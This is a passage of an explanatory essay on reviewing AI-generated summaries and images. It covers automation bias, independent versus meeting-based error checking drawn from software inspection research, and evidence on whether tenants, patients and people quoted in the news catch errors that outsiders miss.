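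This is a clear advantage for the experts, but training may not fully explain it. The three experts were the study's authors, who had refined the guidelines together over several rounds of discussion. The crowd also did better on some categories, including religion, where its kappa was 0.75 against the experts' 0.61. When Barbarestani and colleagues combined five separate crowd answers by majority vote, the result agreed with the experts' joint verdict with a kappa of 0.58, so combining the answers removed much of the crowd's inconsistency.

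The figures are also less reassuring about an expert who works alone. The two experts in the example disagreed on 49 items, a fifth of the total, so the verdict on those items would have depended on which expert reviewed them. In 34 of the 49, the same expert saw targeting where the other did not.

A written standard can help, but its wording matters a lot. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the same 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence and settings. It verified 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Human experts can also disagree when they share a scale. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two ratings of each of 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07.

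Even perfect agreement would not prove that reviewers are right, because kappa measures only their agreement with one another. If two minute-takers from London both pass the loose coat hook, they agree completely and are both wrong. Low agreement does show that somebody is mistaken when the question has one right answer.

Training can produce this kind of shared error, because it teaches people the same categories and the same places to look. In one study, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that about 83% of the radiologists missed it. A second radiologist would usually have missed it too and confirmed the first one's report. The study does not show that outsiders would do better, because the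 cause was narrow attention, and an untrained person given the same task might also have missed the gorilla.

Misrepresentation is even harder to judge because there may be no single right answer. If three experts agree that a picture of a guide cane is acceptable, they may agree only because none of them uses one.

### How far experts trust a fluent draft

Expert review also depends on the expert actually checking the output. Well-written text might encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

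In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, or telling the model how to revise its draft. When they could edit directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon would have said to wait two weeks before washing one's hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong".

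The AI-assisted answers were better by the surgeons' own standards, even though the surgeons appeared to trust the drafts too much. Other surgeons in the study, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated both kinds of edited answer higher than answers written from scratch for accuracy, completeness and safety. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones. The answers written from scratch were also much shorter, at about 90 characters against 335, which may explain some of the difference. Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so we can't tell from the study what share of errors surgeons missed.

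Scientists also seem to edit polished text lightly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, mainly because the AI text read well. Authors with doctorates edited the AI abstracts substantially more, which reversed the average effect. Expertise may offer some protection, though the amount of editing is a poor measure of errors caught.

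Clinicians reject many bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to examine AI replies to 1,570 patient messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. But several subtle faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failures to escalate a patient's care (1.1 percentage points more frequent). These differences are small, but they are consistent with omissions being harder to notice than false statements.

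The largest measured effects come from experiments on AI advice in which researchers control when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, believing that an AI product had suggested a category for each one. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

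| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Real systems may be wrong less often, and a category on a scan is very different from a page of prose. According to the review, fluent language could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

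Light editing in everyday practice is harder to interpret. In the Davis pilot, physicians typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the notes with available records entirely unedited. Medical Economics (2026) treats the unedited notes as a sign that reliable tools tempt doctors to stop checking. That may be right, but the physicians found no fault in 68% of the notes they evaluated, so many unedited drafts may have needed no changes.

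Experts can also over-trust a list of suspected errors. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians separate samples of the errors their AI system had proposed. Each sample mixed verified errors with candidates the system had rejected. One clinician judged 29 of 30 to be genuine, and the other judged all 16 to be genuine. The system's strict standard may have excluded real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown. The test could not distinguish between these explanations.

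### Checklists, source links and a second reader

One response is to warn reviewers when a particular output looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 available, and the researchers had planted a serious error in the advice for three of them. One group also received a reminder of the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and the trial does not show whether the reminder or the ratings made the difference.

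Explanations from the AI are less promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Links from each statement to its source make checking easier. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much checking matters by having an AI reviewer look for one wrong figure in drafts based on company filings. The reviewer caught a third of the errors with one look at the source and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer checks per draft. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows how misplaced trust can lead to missed errors. A link would take the tenants' reviewer straight from the £50 to the treasurer's words, but it would not reveal that the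 summary leaves out the damp.

A reviewer can catch omissions with a checklist drawn from the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that automated judges (AI models that assess another model's output) overlooked missing facts when asked for a general verdict. They did much better when they checked the note against a list of facts, one at a time. A human reviewer could do the same with a list of every repair mentioned in the recording. Somebody still has to compile that list, and may leave out the damp for the same reason the AI did.

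A second reader is the other common safeguard, although it gives up part of the saving from using one person. Its value depends on what the second reader does. In Fox's audit, adding a second AI model and a tiebreaker to the stricter model raised the share of notes found faulty by only one percentage point. But the second model only voted on errors already identified, so it could not find new ones.

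Readers who search independently can add much more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms (correct passages that a reviewer marks as wrong), which would also accumulate as more reviewers took part. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The systems worked from the altered papers, whereas a reviewer of the tenants' summary can check the recording.

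## The case for group members reviewing separately

Litvak's AI reviewers worked without conferring, and together they found more errors than the best one found alone. The third answer applies the same method to the people described. Its supporters agree with advocates of joint review that the tenants know things no outsider knows, but they would have each tenant write down their findings before anyone talks. In Glasgow, the tenants could do this on their phones before they left the room.

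This argument is only about finding errors, and the tenants might still meet afterwards to settle conflicting marks. Searching for errors in a meeting has drawbacks, since only one person can speak at a time and the others have to listen when they could be reading. People who are unsure may keep quiet or assume that somebody else will raise the point. The first fault mentioned can also draw everyone's attention to the same line.

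### The chance that somebody notices

Suppose n people check a summary that contains a particular error. The first person notices it with probability p1, the second with probability p2, and so on. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The chance that at least one person finds it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) ... (1 − pn)

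If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing the error, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 83%. Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance from 30% to 51%, while the fifth raises it from 76% to 83%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each of the five has a 0.1 chance of marking a given correct statement as wrong, the chance that at least one of them will mark it is 0.41. In a summary with four errors and twenty correct statements, the five would on average mark 3.3 of the errors and 8.2 of the correct statements, so most of the statements they marked would be correct. With thirty such reviewers, the chance that at least one would mark a given correct statement rises to 0.96.

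An obvious remedy is to accept a correction only if several people mark the same fault. The table gives the chance that a mark is accepted under different rules, again with five independent reviewers.

| Marks required | Error that each reviewer notices with chance 0.3 | Error that only one reviewer can see, and notices with chance 0.9 | Correct statement that each reviewer wrongly marks with chance 0.1 |
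|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 90% | 41% |
| Two | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% | 0% | 1% |

A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, but the five reviewers then catch an ordinary error about half as often as one of them would alone. They never catch an error that only one of them can see. If five tenants check the summary and only one heard the complaint about damp, the other four will find nothing missing and outvote the correction.

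It makes more sense to keep every mark and treat it as a question to check. A false alarm about a figure is quick to resolve, since the treasurer can check the £50 against the association's letter in a few seconds. False alarms about tone or emphasis take longer, and the thirty tenants could raise a lot of them.

### Shared blind spots

The formula holds only if one reviewer's chance of missing an error does not depend on whether the others missed it. People with similar training or experience often miss the same things, as the radiologists did with the gorilla.

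Suppose half the errors in a summary are invisible to every tenant, and each tenant has a 60% chance of noticing each of the rest. Each tenant then finds 30% of the errors on average. Five tenants together find about 49%, well below the 83% that the formula predicts, and adding more tenants can't raise the total above 50%. An outsider who notices only a fifth of the hidden errors would add ten percentage points. This could happen in Glasgow if the treasurer spoke unclearly and everyone in the room heard "fifty". The tenants would all pass the wrong figure, but a trained checker with the letter would catch it.

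Differences between reviewers have the opposite effect. Suppose a summary has five errors, and each of five tenants can see only one, with no two seeing the same one. Each tenant finds 20% of the errors, so the formula would predict 67% for the group, but together they find all five. This is the best mathematical reason to ask several members of an affected group, provided that they know different things. Five tenants from the same landing may find little more than one of them would alone.

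Researchers have studied this problem in software inspection, in which people read a program or its specification (a document setting out what the program must do) to find defects before release. In *What Makes Inspections Work?* (1997), Porter and Votta describe an experiment with 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, in 23 teams of three. Some reviewers searched however they liked, and some used a general checklist. Others followed a procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions, with each team member assigned a different class. These specialised reviewers found more of the defects they were looking for and no fewer of the rest. Reviewers who used the general checklist did no better than those who had no set method.

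The tenants could divide the work in a similar way. One could check figures, another could check names, and a third could read the summary only for omissions, which is the most important check for the damp.

Separate searches also let a group estimate how many errors nobody has found. Porter, Toman and colleagues (1995), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, planned to do this with capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one tenant finds six errors and another finds four, including three of the same ones, the second has found half of the first tenant's errors. If she has also found half of all the errors, there are eight in total. The two have found seven between them, so about one remains. Discussion during the search would spoil the estimate because the overlap would no longer be accidental. The estimate also relies on the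 independence assumption, and it comes out too low if both tenants tend to miss the same errors. Porter and colleagues were still testing whether their data suited the method.

### Inspections with and without meetings

In a traditional software inspection, several people read a document alone and then meet to go through it. Supporters of the meeting have long believed that it reveals many defects that individual readers miss. A meeting gain is a defect that someone first finds in the meeting, and a meeting loss is one that an individual had already found but the group leaves out of its report.

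Two studies at AT&T measured meeting gains, the share of defects first found in the meeting. The gain was about 5% in design inspections but averaged 33% across more than 100 code inspections, where individual meetings ranged from zero to about 80%. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) examined why gains varied and found that high gains were associated with particular developers, whichever team they were on. When asked how they worked, some developers said they searched for defects beforehand, while others said they read the code only to become familiar with it and saved the search for the meeting. A reviewer who does not search beforehand will produce a large meeting gain even if the discussion contributes nothing.

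The researchers also had usable notes from 40% of the code inspections. In those inspections, only 30% of the meeting gains came during or just after a visible discussion. People may have found many of the others because they were looking at the code a second time. The notes cannot rule out slower effects, such as a remark early in a meeting that helps someone find a defect an hour later.

McCarthy and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of talking from the effect of a second look. Some reviewers spent the meeting time searching alone again. Twenty-one graduate students, in seven teams of three, inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had not planted any faults, but had found 42 in the first and 26 in the second. Every method had two sessions of up to two and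 a half hours.

| First session | Second session | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone, without taking notes | Meet to search for faults | 19% |
| Search alone | Meet to collect faults and look for more | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

The gap is large, but the averages exaggerate it somewhat, because four of the five results for the method without a meeting came from the water-level document, on which every method did better. That method still came first on each document, with 47% against 38% and 29% on the water-level document, and 42% against 23% and 15% on the cruise control document. There were only 13 results in all, however, and several of these percentages are each based on a single team. Teams that searched alone in the first session found similar numbers of faults in that session whether or not they were going to meet, which suggests that the difference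 arose in the second session.

Porter and Votta report that when the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers, inspections without meetings again found more defects. The researchers also checked whether meetings were better at finding a particular kind of defect, even if they found fewer overall. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, 5 of 42 defects turned up more often in inspections with meetings. Only one of those differences was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance in 42 comparisons.

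An independent experiment at the University of Hawaii gave weaker support for separate review than the Maryland result. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, had 24 groups of three review software through a computer system, with and without meetings. Reviewing with meetings took significantly more effort, and the groups did not find significantly more defects that way. This gives no reason to hold a meeting, but it does not show that people find more when they work apart. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, reanalysed both experiments in a common framework and found that most of the results were similar.

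These studies compare groups with the same number of people working separately, but in practice the alternative to a group is often one expert. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles*, a thesis reporting two experiments with business software, makes both comparisons. Groups found more true defects than the average individual did, but not more than the same number of individuals whose findings the researcher pooled. A meeting of tenants could therefore find more errors than a solo reviewer but fewer than the same tenants would find working separately.

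### The defects that meetings lose

In a meeting, a group can also drop errors that its members have already found. In *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, Halling and Biffl (2002) studied 31 teams of computer science students in Vienna who inspected a requirements document. They compared what each team reported after meeting with a combined list of everything its members had found alone. The combined lists contained significantly more true defects, both minor and severe.

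*An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings* (Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, 2003) reports that the Vienna meetings lost 32% of the true defects on average and gained 23%, for a net loss of about 9%. Teams varied so much (the standard deviation was 34 percentage points) that some must have made large net gains. Halling and Biffl found that teams that put more effort into their meetings tended to make larger gains, so a rushed meeting may be the worst arrangement.

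The comparison does favour separate review by design. A combined list includes every defect that anyone found, and this measure doesn't count false alarms against it. A meeting can score higher only if the group finds more new defects than it drops.

In the Maryland experiment, meetings lost only about 5% of what individuals had found. The Vienna teams had five or six members on average, compared with three in Maryland, so they may have had more reports to discuss and more people to disagree with each one. Neither study tested whether team size explained the difference.

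Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001), in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, studied more than a hundred undergraduates who inspected requirements documents. Meetings again lost more defects than they gained. The most important finding for the tenants is that most of the lost defects were ones that only one team member had found. Likewise, in the Vienna data, a team was less likely to lose a defect the more of its members had noticed it beforehand.

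Dropping these reports can be reasonable. With the probabilities used earlier, exactly one of five reviewers will mark a real error 36% of the time, and exactly one will mark a correct statement 33% of the time. If all five are equally able to judge the line, a lone mark is almost no evidence that anything is wrong with it. But a lone mark is strong evidence when the person who made it knows something the others do not. Mrs Petrie knows what she said about the lift, even if the other four people at her table were not listening. A meeting that gives her objection the same weight as any other lone objection will lose the corrections that made it worth asking the tenants.

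Even when marks are collected beforehand, they can be lost if the group can still talk members out of them later. In the Vienna experiment, the students wrote down what they found before they met, but still lost a third of it in the meetings. The group has to keep the written list after the meeting, with a reason beside any item it decides to drop.

Grünbacher and colleagues tried something close to this with 37 students in seven teams. Each student first searched for defects alone, then separately rated every reported defect from 1 (not a defect) to 5 (a major one). Software showed where the ratings diverged, and the teams discussed only those items. They lost 2.7% of the true defects, and four of the seven teams lost none. The result is not directly comparable with the earlier 32%, because these teams had the simpler task of discussing defects without looking for new ones. It suggests,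 though, that a group can discuss its findings without losing many of them.

### False alarms and cost

Separate review produces more false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic. The Maryland inspections without meetings found the most defects but also produced the most false alarms. Johnson and Tjahjono likewise found that meetings were significantly better at reducing false alarms, and their participants preferred meetings. Porter and Votta conclude that meetings are hard to justify for finding defects but can still filter out false alarms and help a group make decisions.

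In the Vienna experiment with the rating software, though, the teams filtered out only 15.5% of their false alarms on average. The team that removed the most false alarms (30.1%) also removed the most true defects (15.6%). Grünbacher and colleagues note that losing a true defect is usually much worse than keeping a false one. That is probably also the case for errors about the tenants' rent and repairs, but a housing officer who receives forty queries about one page might stop reading them.

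The main drawbacks of meetings in software companies are that they take up several people's time at once and are hard to schedule. Porter and colleagues point out that a large project may hold hundreds of inspections, each with five or more participants, and that full calendars keep pushing the meetings back. At Lucent, a telephone equipment company, developers replaced the meeting with a website where reviewers could see one another's comments almost immediately. Porter and Votta report that in early results, inspections finished about 25% sooner with no apparent drop in quality. Because reviewers could read each other's findings while they searched, this was not separate review in the sense used here. It is evidence that a team can do without the meeting, but not that hiding the comments helps.

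Adding reviewers also takes more of people's time and doesn't always find more defects. In an 18-month experiment on 88 code inspections at the same company, two reviewers did better than one, but four did no better than two. The formula would predict a clear benefit from the extra pair. These reviewers did meet, so meeting losses might have cancelled out the benefit, or people in larger teams may have made less effort. The extra reviewers may also have found the same defects as the others, although separate teams that inspected the same code found few defects in common.

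The tenants, by contrast, are already in one room, so a short discussion needs no scheduling. Reviewing separately would require a working app for thirty people to mark a page on their phones, and some way to combine the marks. Tenants who cannot easily read a phone screen would need help.

### From specifications to descriptions of people

All of these experiments needed a list of true defects to score the reviewers against. The Vienna researchers planted the defects, and the Maryland researchers searched the documents for them themselves. A tenants' summary also has right answers about the £50, Mrs Petrie's remark and the coat hook. Researchers could plant similar errors in a summary and count how many the tenants found apart and together. The arithmetic and the evidence on meeting losses should apply fairly well to such errors.

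They apply less well to misrepresentation. If one tenant thinks the summary makes the whole block sound hostile and the others talk her out of it, an inspection researcher would need to know whether she was right before counting her dropped objection as a meeting loss, and there may be no answer to look up. Her objection might also be a minority view that the group ought to record even if most tenants reject it. Separate review preserves the objection long enough for someone to consider it, but does not establish whether it is correct.

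The inspectors also all had the same information. Grünbacher and colleagues designed their document so that a reader could find every planted defect without consulting anything else. Tenants remember different parts of the evening, which could help either method. Their separate marks would overlap less, so combining them would add more. But discussion might also let two tenants put together facts that neither could use alone. For example, one may remember a remark about ground-floor walls, while another knows that the speaker was describing damp. The experiments gave inspectors little opportunity to put facts together in this way.

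Finally, the documents were not about the inspectors, so they did not face the pressure that neighbours can put on one another. That pressure could make meeting losses worse than they were in the laboratory, and marking errors privately on a phone would avoid some of it. Privacy also makes it easier for Mr Lal to mark an accurate but embarrassing remark as an error, because nobody who heard him say it would see the mark in time to object.

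## Do the people described see errors that outsiders miss?

Asking thirty tenants to mark a summary on their phones is worthwhile only if they notice errors that a trained checker would miss. No available study tests this directly by having insiders and outsiders review the same outputs separately and scoring both groups against an answer key that neither wrote. The existing studies cover quite different kinds of error, and inside knowledge may matter a great deal for some kinds and hardly at all for others.

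### What a gesture or a phrase means locally

The closest comparison of insiders with outsiders is a Chicago study, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), in which two community members and two graduate students labeled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 users connected with Gakirah Barnes, a gang member who died in 2014 at 17. The researchers wanted to train software to detect aggression and grief among gang-involved young people.

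A local violence prevention organisation chose the two community members, a man in his early twenties and a woman in her late twenties who was one of its outreach workers. Both were African American. The researchers gave them no definitions of the three labels because they wanted to learn how people from the area would use the labels. The students, one African American and one white, were master's students in social work. They learned about local gangs and their rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and labelled 100 practice tweets with feedback. The community members provided part of this training, so the students already had some inside knowledge.

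Patton and colleagues measured how closely the labels matched, using a correlation on which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Label | Between the community members | Between the students | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On loss and substance use, the trained outsiders came close to the insiders, but on aggression they did not. Although the students disagreed with each other about aggression less often (on 5.7% of tweets, against 13.4% for the community members), they rarely used the label. They applied it to 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets, while the community members applied it to 13.4% and 20.3%, so most of the students' matches were tweets that neither had called aggressive. Leaving out such tweets gives a more informative comparison. The published percentages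 imply that when at least one community member called a tweet aggressive, both did about 43% of the time, compared with about 15% for the students.

A researcher then interviewed the community members about 60 tweets on which the annotators had disagreed. Their explanations mostly concerned places, people and hand signs. The woman labelled a picture of a handmade card as loss because she recognised the card as the kind people make in prison and send home. Both thought a house with a queue outside was used to sell drugs. Both immediately recognised a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect.

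Hand signs probably explain much of the gap on aggression. Community members and students disagreed about aggression on 19% of all tweets, but on about 42% of the 572 tweets that showed a hand gesture. In roughly 95% of their disagreements about aggression, the community members saw it and the students did not. Neither student was significantly more likely to label a tweet aggressive when the picture showed a gesture. Patton and colleagues conclude that hiring more non-experts would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

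The study still does not show that the insiders were right. Each side had only two people, so any difference could come from the individuals rather than their backgrounds. There was also no settled right answer to score the labels against, and a correlation measures only consistency. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community members may have flagged more tweets because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have held back for fear of stereotyping Black teenagers. Either motive would change the labels even if neither group understood the tweets better. To find out who read the threats correctly, the researchers would have needed to know what the users meant or what happened after they posted.

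The interviews are better evidence than the correlations. A reviewer who sees only anonymous faces in a drawing of dead rappers has missed something, whatever labels that reviewer and an insider choose. An outsider could perhaps identify the rappers with an hour's searching, but only if they suspected that the faces belonged to real people. The Glasgow coat hook is a similar case because it looks like an ordinary repair.

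### Facts about a person's own life

Patients have a stronger claim to special knowledge because a medical note is about their own bodies and what they said. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed people at three US health systems that let patients read their doctors' notes online (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, 2020). They sent 136,815 invitations in 2017, and 29,656 people (21.7%) replied, of whom 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes.

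About 4,830 of the readers (21.1%) had found what they thought was a mistake, not counting misspellings. When asked about the worst one, 42.3% of this group called it serious, including 480 people who called it very serious. So about 9% of all readers reported a mistake they considered serious.

These figures are shares of patients. The rate per note must be lower, because Bell and colleagues asked whether people had ever found a mistake, and half had read four or more notes. People with a complaint may also have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody who ignored the invitation had found a mistake, the share of everyone invited who reported one would still be 3.5%.

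Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The table lists the main kinds, and the last column gives a judgement about what evidence could confirm each one. Some patients described two kinds, so the shares overlap.

| Kind of mistake | Share of reports | A patient's example | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | Lung cancer in a patient who had never had it | Test results and earlier records |
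| Medical history | 23.9% | No hand pain, in a pianist who had come about hand pain | A recording of the visit |
| Medication or allergies | 14.0% | A severe allergy left out before an operation | Earlier records, or the patient |
| Tests and results | 8.4% | Two cancerous lymph nodes in the summary, three in the full report | The full report |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | Examinations that never took place | The patient, or a video |
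| Social history | 6.7% | Social drinking, in a patient sober for six years | Mostly the patient's word |
| Conversations | 6.7% | A discussion of risks that never took place | A recording of the visit |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | Records mixed up with those of a namesake | Identity details in both files |
| Left and right | 3.4% | The wrong eye listed for surgery | A scan, or the patient |

Bell and colleagues did not check any of the patients' reports against the records. They acknowledge that some reports may reflect disagreements between patient and doctor, or may not describe errors at all. They also note that checking the records could not verify every report, because a doctor who missed something would not have written it down. They cite one study that indirectly supports the patients, in which people posing as patients visited doctors unannounced and researchers compared the doctors'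 notes with audio recordings. Some findings in the notes did not correspond to anything in the visit, and several of Bell's respondents had the same complaint about their own notes.

Most of the kinds of error in the table leave evidence somewhere. The patient's advantage is often knowing that there is something to look for. The patient with three cancerous lymph nodes noticed a discrepancy between two documents. The doctor could also have read both, but had read only the summary. According to the patient, the correction changed the treatment.

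Patients cannot check the parts of a record they do not understand. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, Freise, Neves and colleagues (2021) surveyed users of a London patient portal and received 210 responses, some from the same people on different visits. In 26.7% of responses, patients had found at least some of the record difficult to follow, often because of abbreviations or unexplained test results. In 12.4%, they reported errors, including wrong addresses, missing appointments and a blood glucose result that seemed to belong to someone else. Patients needed no medical training to spot these errors, but a wrong drug dose or a misread scan would have been much harder to catch.

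No published study appears to have had patients systematically check AI-drafted notes. Taylor and colleagues and Guo and colleagues relied on clinicians' judgements and edits. Researchers have mostly asked patients what they expect to go wrong. Before introducing an AI scribe, UC Davis Health surveyed patients, and the roughly 1,900 who responded worried most about accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*.

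The Dutch study *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) came closer. The researchers observed 535 consultations with 12 general practitioners, before and after the doctors started using a scribe. Notes made with the scribe contained about 20% fewer symptoms, but more signs (what the doctor observes) and more about the treatment plan. Patients report the symptoms, so they would be the obvious people to ask whether the notes left out anything important. The researchers interviewed 48 patients about their experience of the tool. Some thought a scribe might miss sarcasm or facial expressions, while others trusted the doctor to correct the summary. But the study does not report that anyone asked them to check their own notes. The mix of complaints also differed somewhat between the two periods, so omissions may not explain the whole drop in symptoms.

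*Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports similar findings. AI summaries of clinical conversations scored lower than reference summaries on correctness and on covering what mattered to the patient, and the models were poor at capturing personal, emotional and value-based information.

Individual cases have been reported. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, retells an Australian broadcaster's account of Rebecca Green, who agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe. After surgery for kidney stones, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. It described her as taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and gave this as a possible cause of earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that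 the letter could harm her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not work out how the reference to mushrooms had got into it.

Green thought a proper review before the letter went out could have caught the error. She may be right, since a doctor with the recording could have searched it for any mention of mushrooms. But a doctor would have had little reason to search, because a drug habit made medical sense as an explanation for the bleeding, whereas Green knew the claim was false when she first read it.

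### Misquotation and missing context

Studies of newspapers are much larger. In 1936, Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three American papers and asked the people they cited to look for errors. Researchers have repeated his method ever since. It suits this question well because the reviewers are people whose words the articles report, and each of them works alone. The largest of these surveys, published by Scott Maier in 2005, covered 14 US newspapers. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares its results with those from Swiss and Italian newspapers. In the United States, 3,287 of 4,800 people returned the questionnaire, and in Switzerland 504 of 1,000 did. Too few people responded in Italy for the results to be much use.

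| What people reported | US stories | Swiss stories |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one factual error** | 48% | 60% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| **At least one misleading passage, though technically correct** | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Quotation distorted or out of context | 21.3% | 28.0% |
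| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |

Maier's results were typical. Eight surveys between 1936 and 2005 found errors in 41% to 61% of stories, according to figures Stray reproduces from Maier's paper. Most of the errors seem to have been small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the Americans rated factual errors 2.8 on average.

The lower half of the table is more interesting for AI summaries because it describes misrepresentation. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report that 61% of US stories had a factual error or a misrepresentation. Subtracting the 48% with a factual error leaves about 13% where the person cited found every fact correct but still thought the story misleading. NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen* describes a similar split in a survey of people who had appeared in local television news in Cleveland. They rated the stories' factual accuracy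 fairly high but were much more critical of their overall accuracy.

Complaints about missing information top the list of misleading faults in both countries, and the Glasgow damp is a fault of this kind. But the people surveyed differed from the ground-floor tenants. In the US survey, 36.7% were government officials and 19.4% came from business. Such people know the subject but also have a stake in how the story reads. When a spokesman says a story lacked essential information, he may have noticed a real gap, or he may mean that the reporter left out his side's best argument.

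Reporters often rejected the complaints. Porlezza and colleagues cite Tillinghast, who asked both the reporters and the people complaining in 1982 and concluded that much of what people called error was a difference of opinion. Maier found the same in a study of numbers in the news, especially where there was room for interpretation. Misquotation is also less clear-cut than its classification as a factual error suggests. Some of the people who told Maier that a paper had misquoted them may just have wished they had put it differently, like the interviewees who reworded their transcripts for Hagens.

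Porlezza and colleagues report that researchers in Ireland fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them (54%). Maier's respondents found factual errors in a similar share of stories, 48%. The match may be a coincidence, because the Porlezza sample was small and came from a different country than Maier's, and similar totals can hide quite different errors. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that careful outside checkers find far fewer plain factual errors than the people in the story.

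Newspapers corrected very few of the errors. In a later study by Maier, which Slate describes, people cited in the news reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the papers corrected 23 of those stories. Maier relied on the people cited to judge what was an error. Even if half of the reported errors were not real, nearly all the real ones would still have gone uncorrected.

### Stereotypes in generated images

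An AI-generated image can't be checked against a source, so people who review it have to judge it by what they know of the lives it shows. The workshops with blind people and with residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu are one recent example. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes several others.

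Disabled people in focus groups run by Mack and colleagues examined generated images of disability. The people in the pictures often looked sad, lonely or inactive. Many pictures gave more prominence to the wheelchair or other equipment than to the person using it, which participants called dehumanising. Comparisons with outsiders are rarer, but Hall and colleagues provide one in their study of people who rated AI images of different parts of the world. Raters from outside the region shown tended to overlook realistic pictures and prefer exaggerated, stereotyped ones.

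Automated scoring can go wrong in the same way. Thieme and colleagues note that common measures of image quality often penalise authentic pictures of assistive equipment and reward incorrect ones, such as a Braille display drawn as a sheet of paper. A Braille display is an electronic device with pins that rise and fall, and a sighted reviewer who has never seen one could easily make the same mistake.

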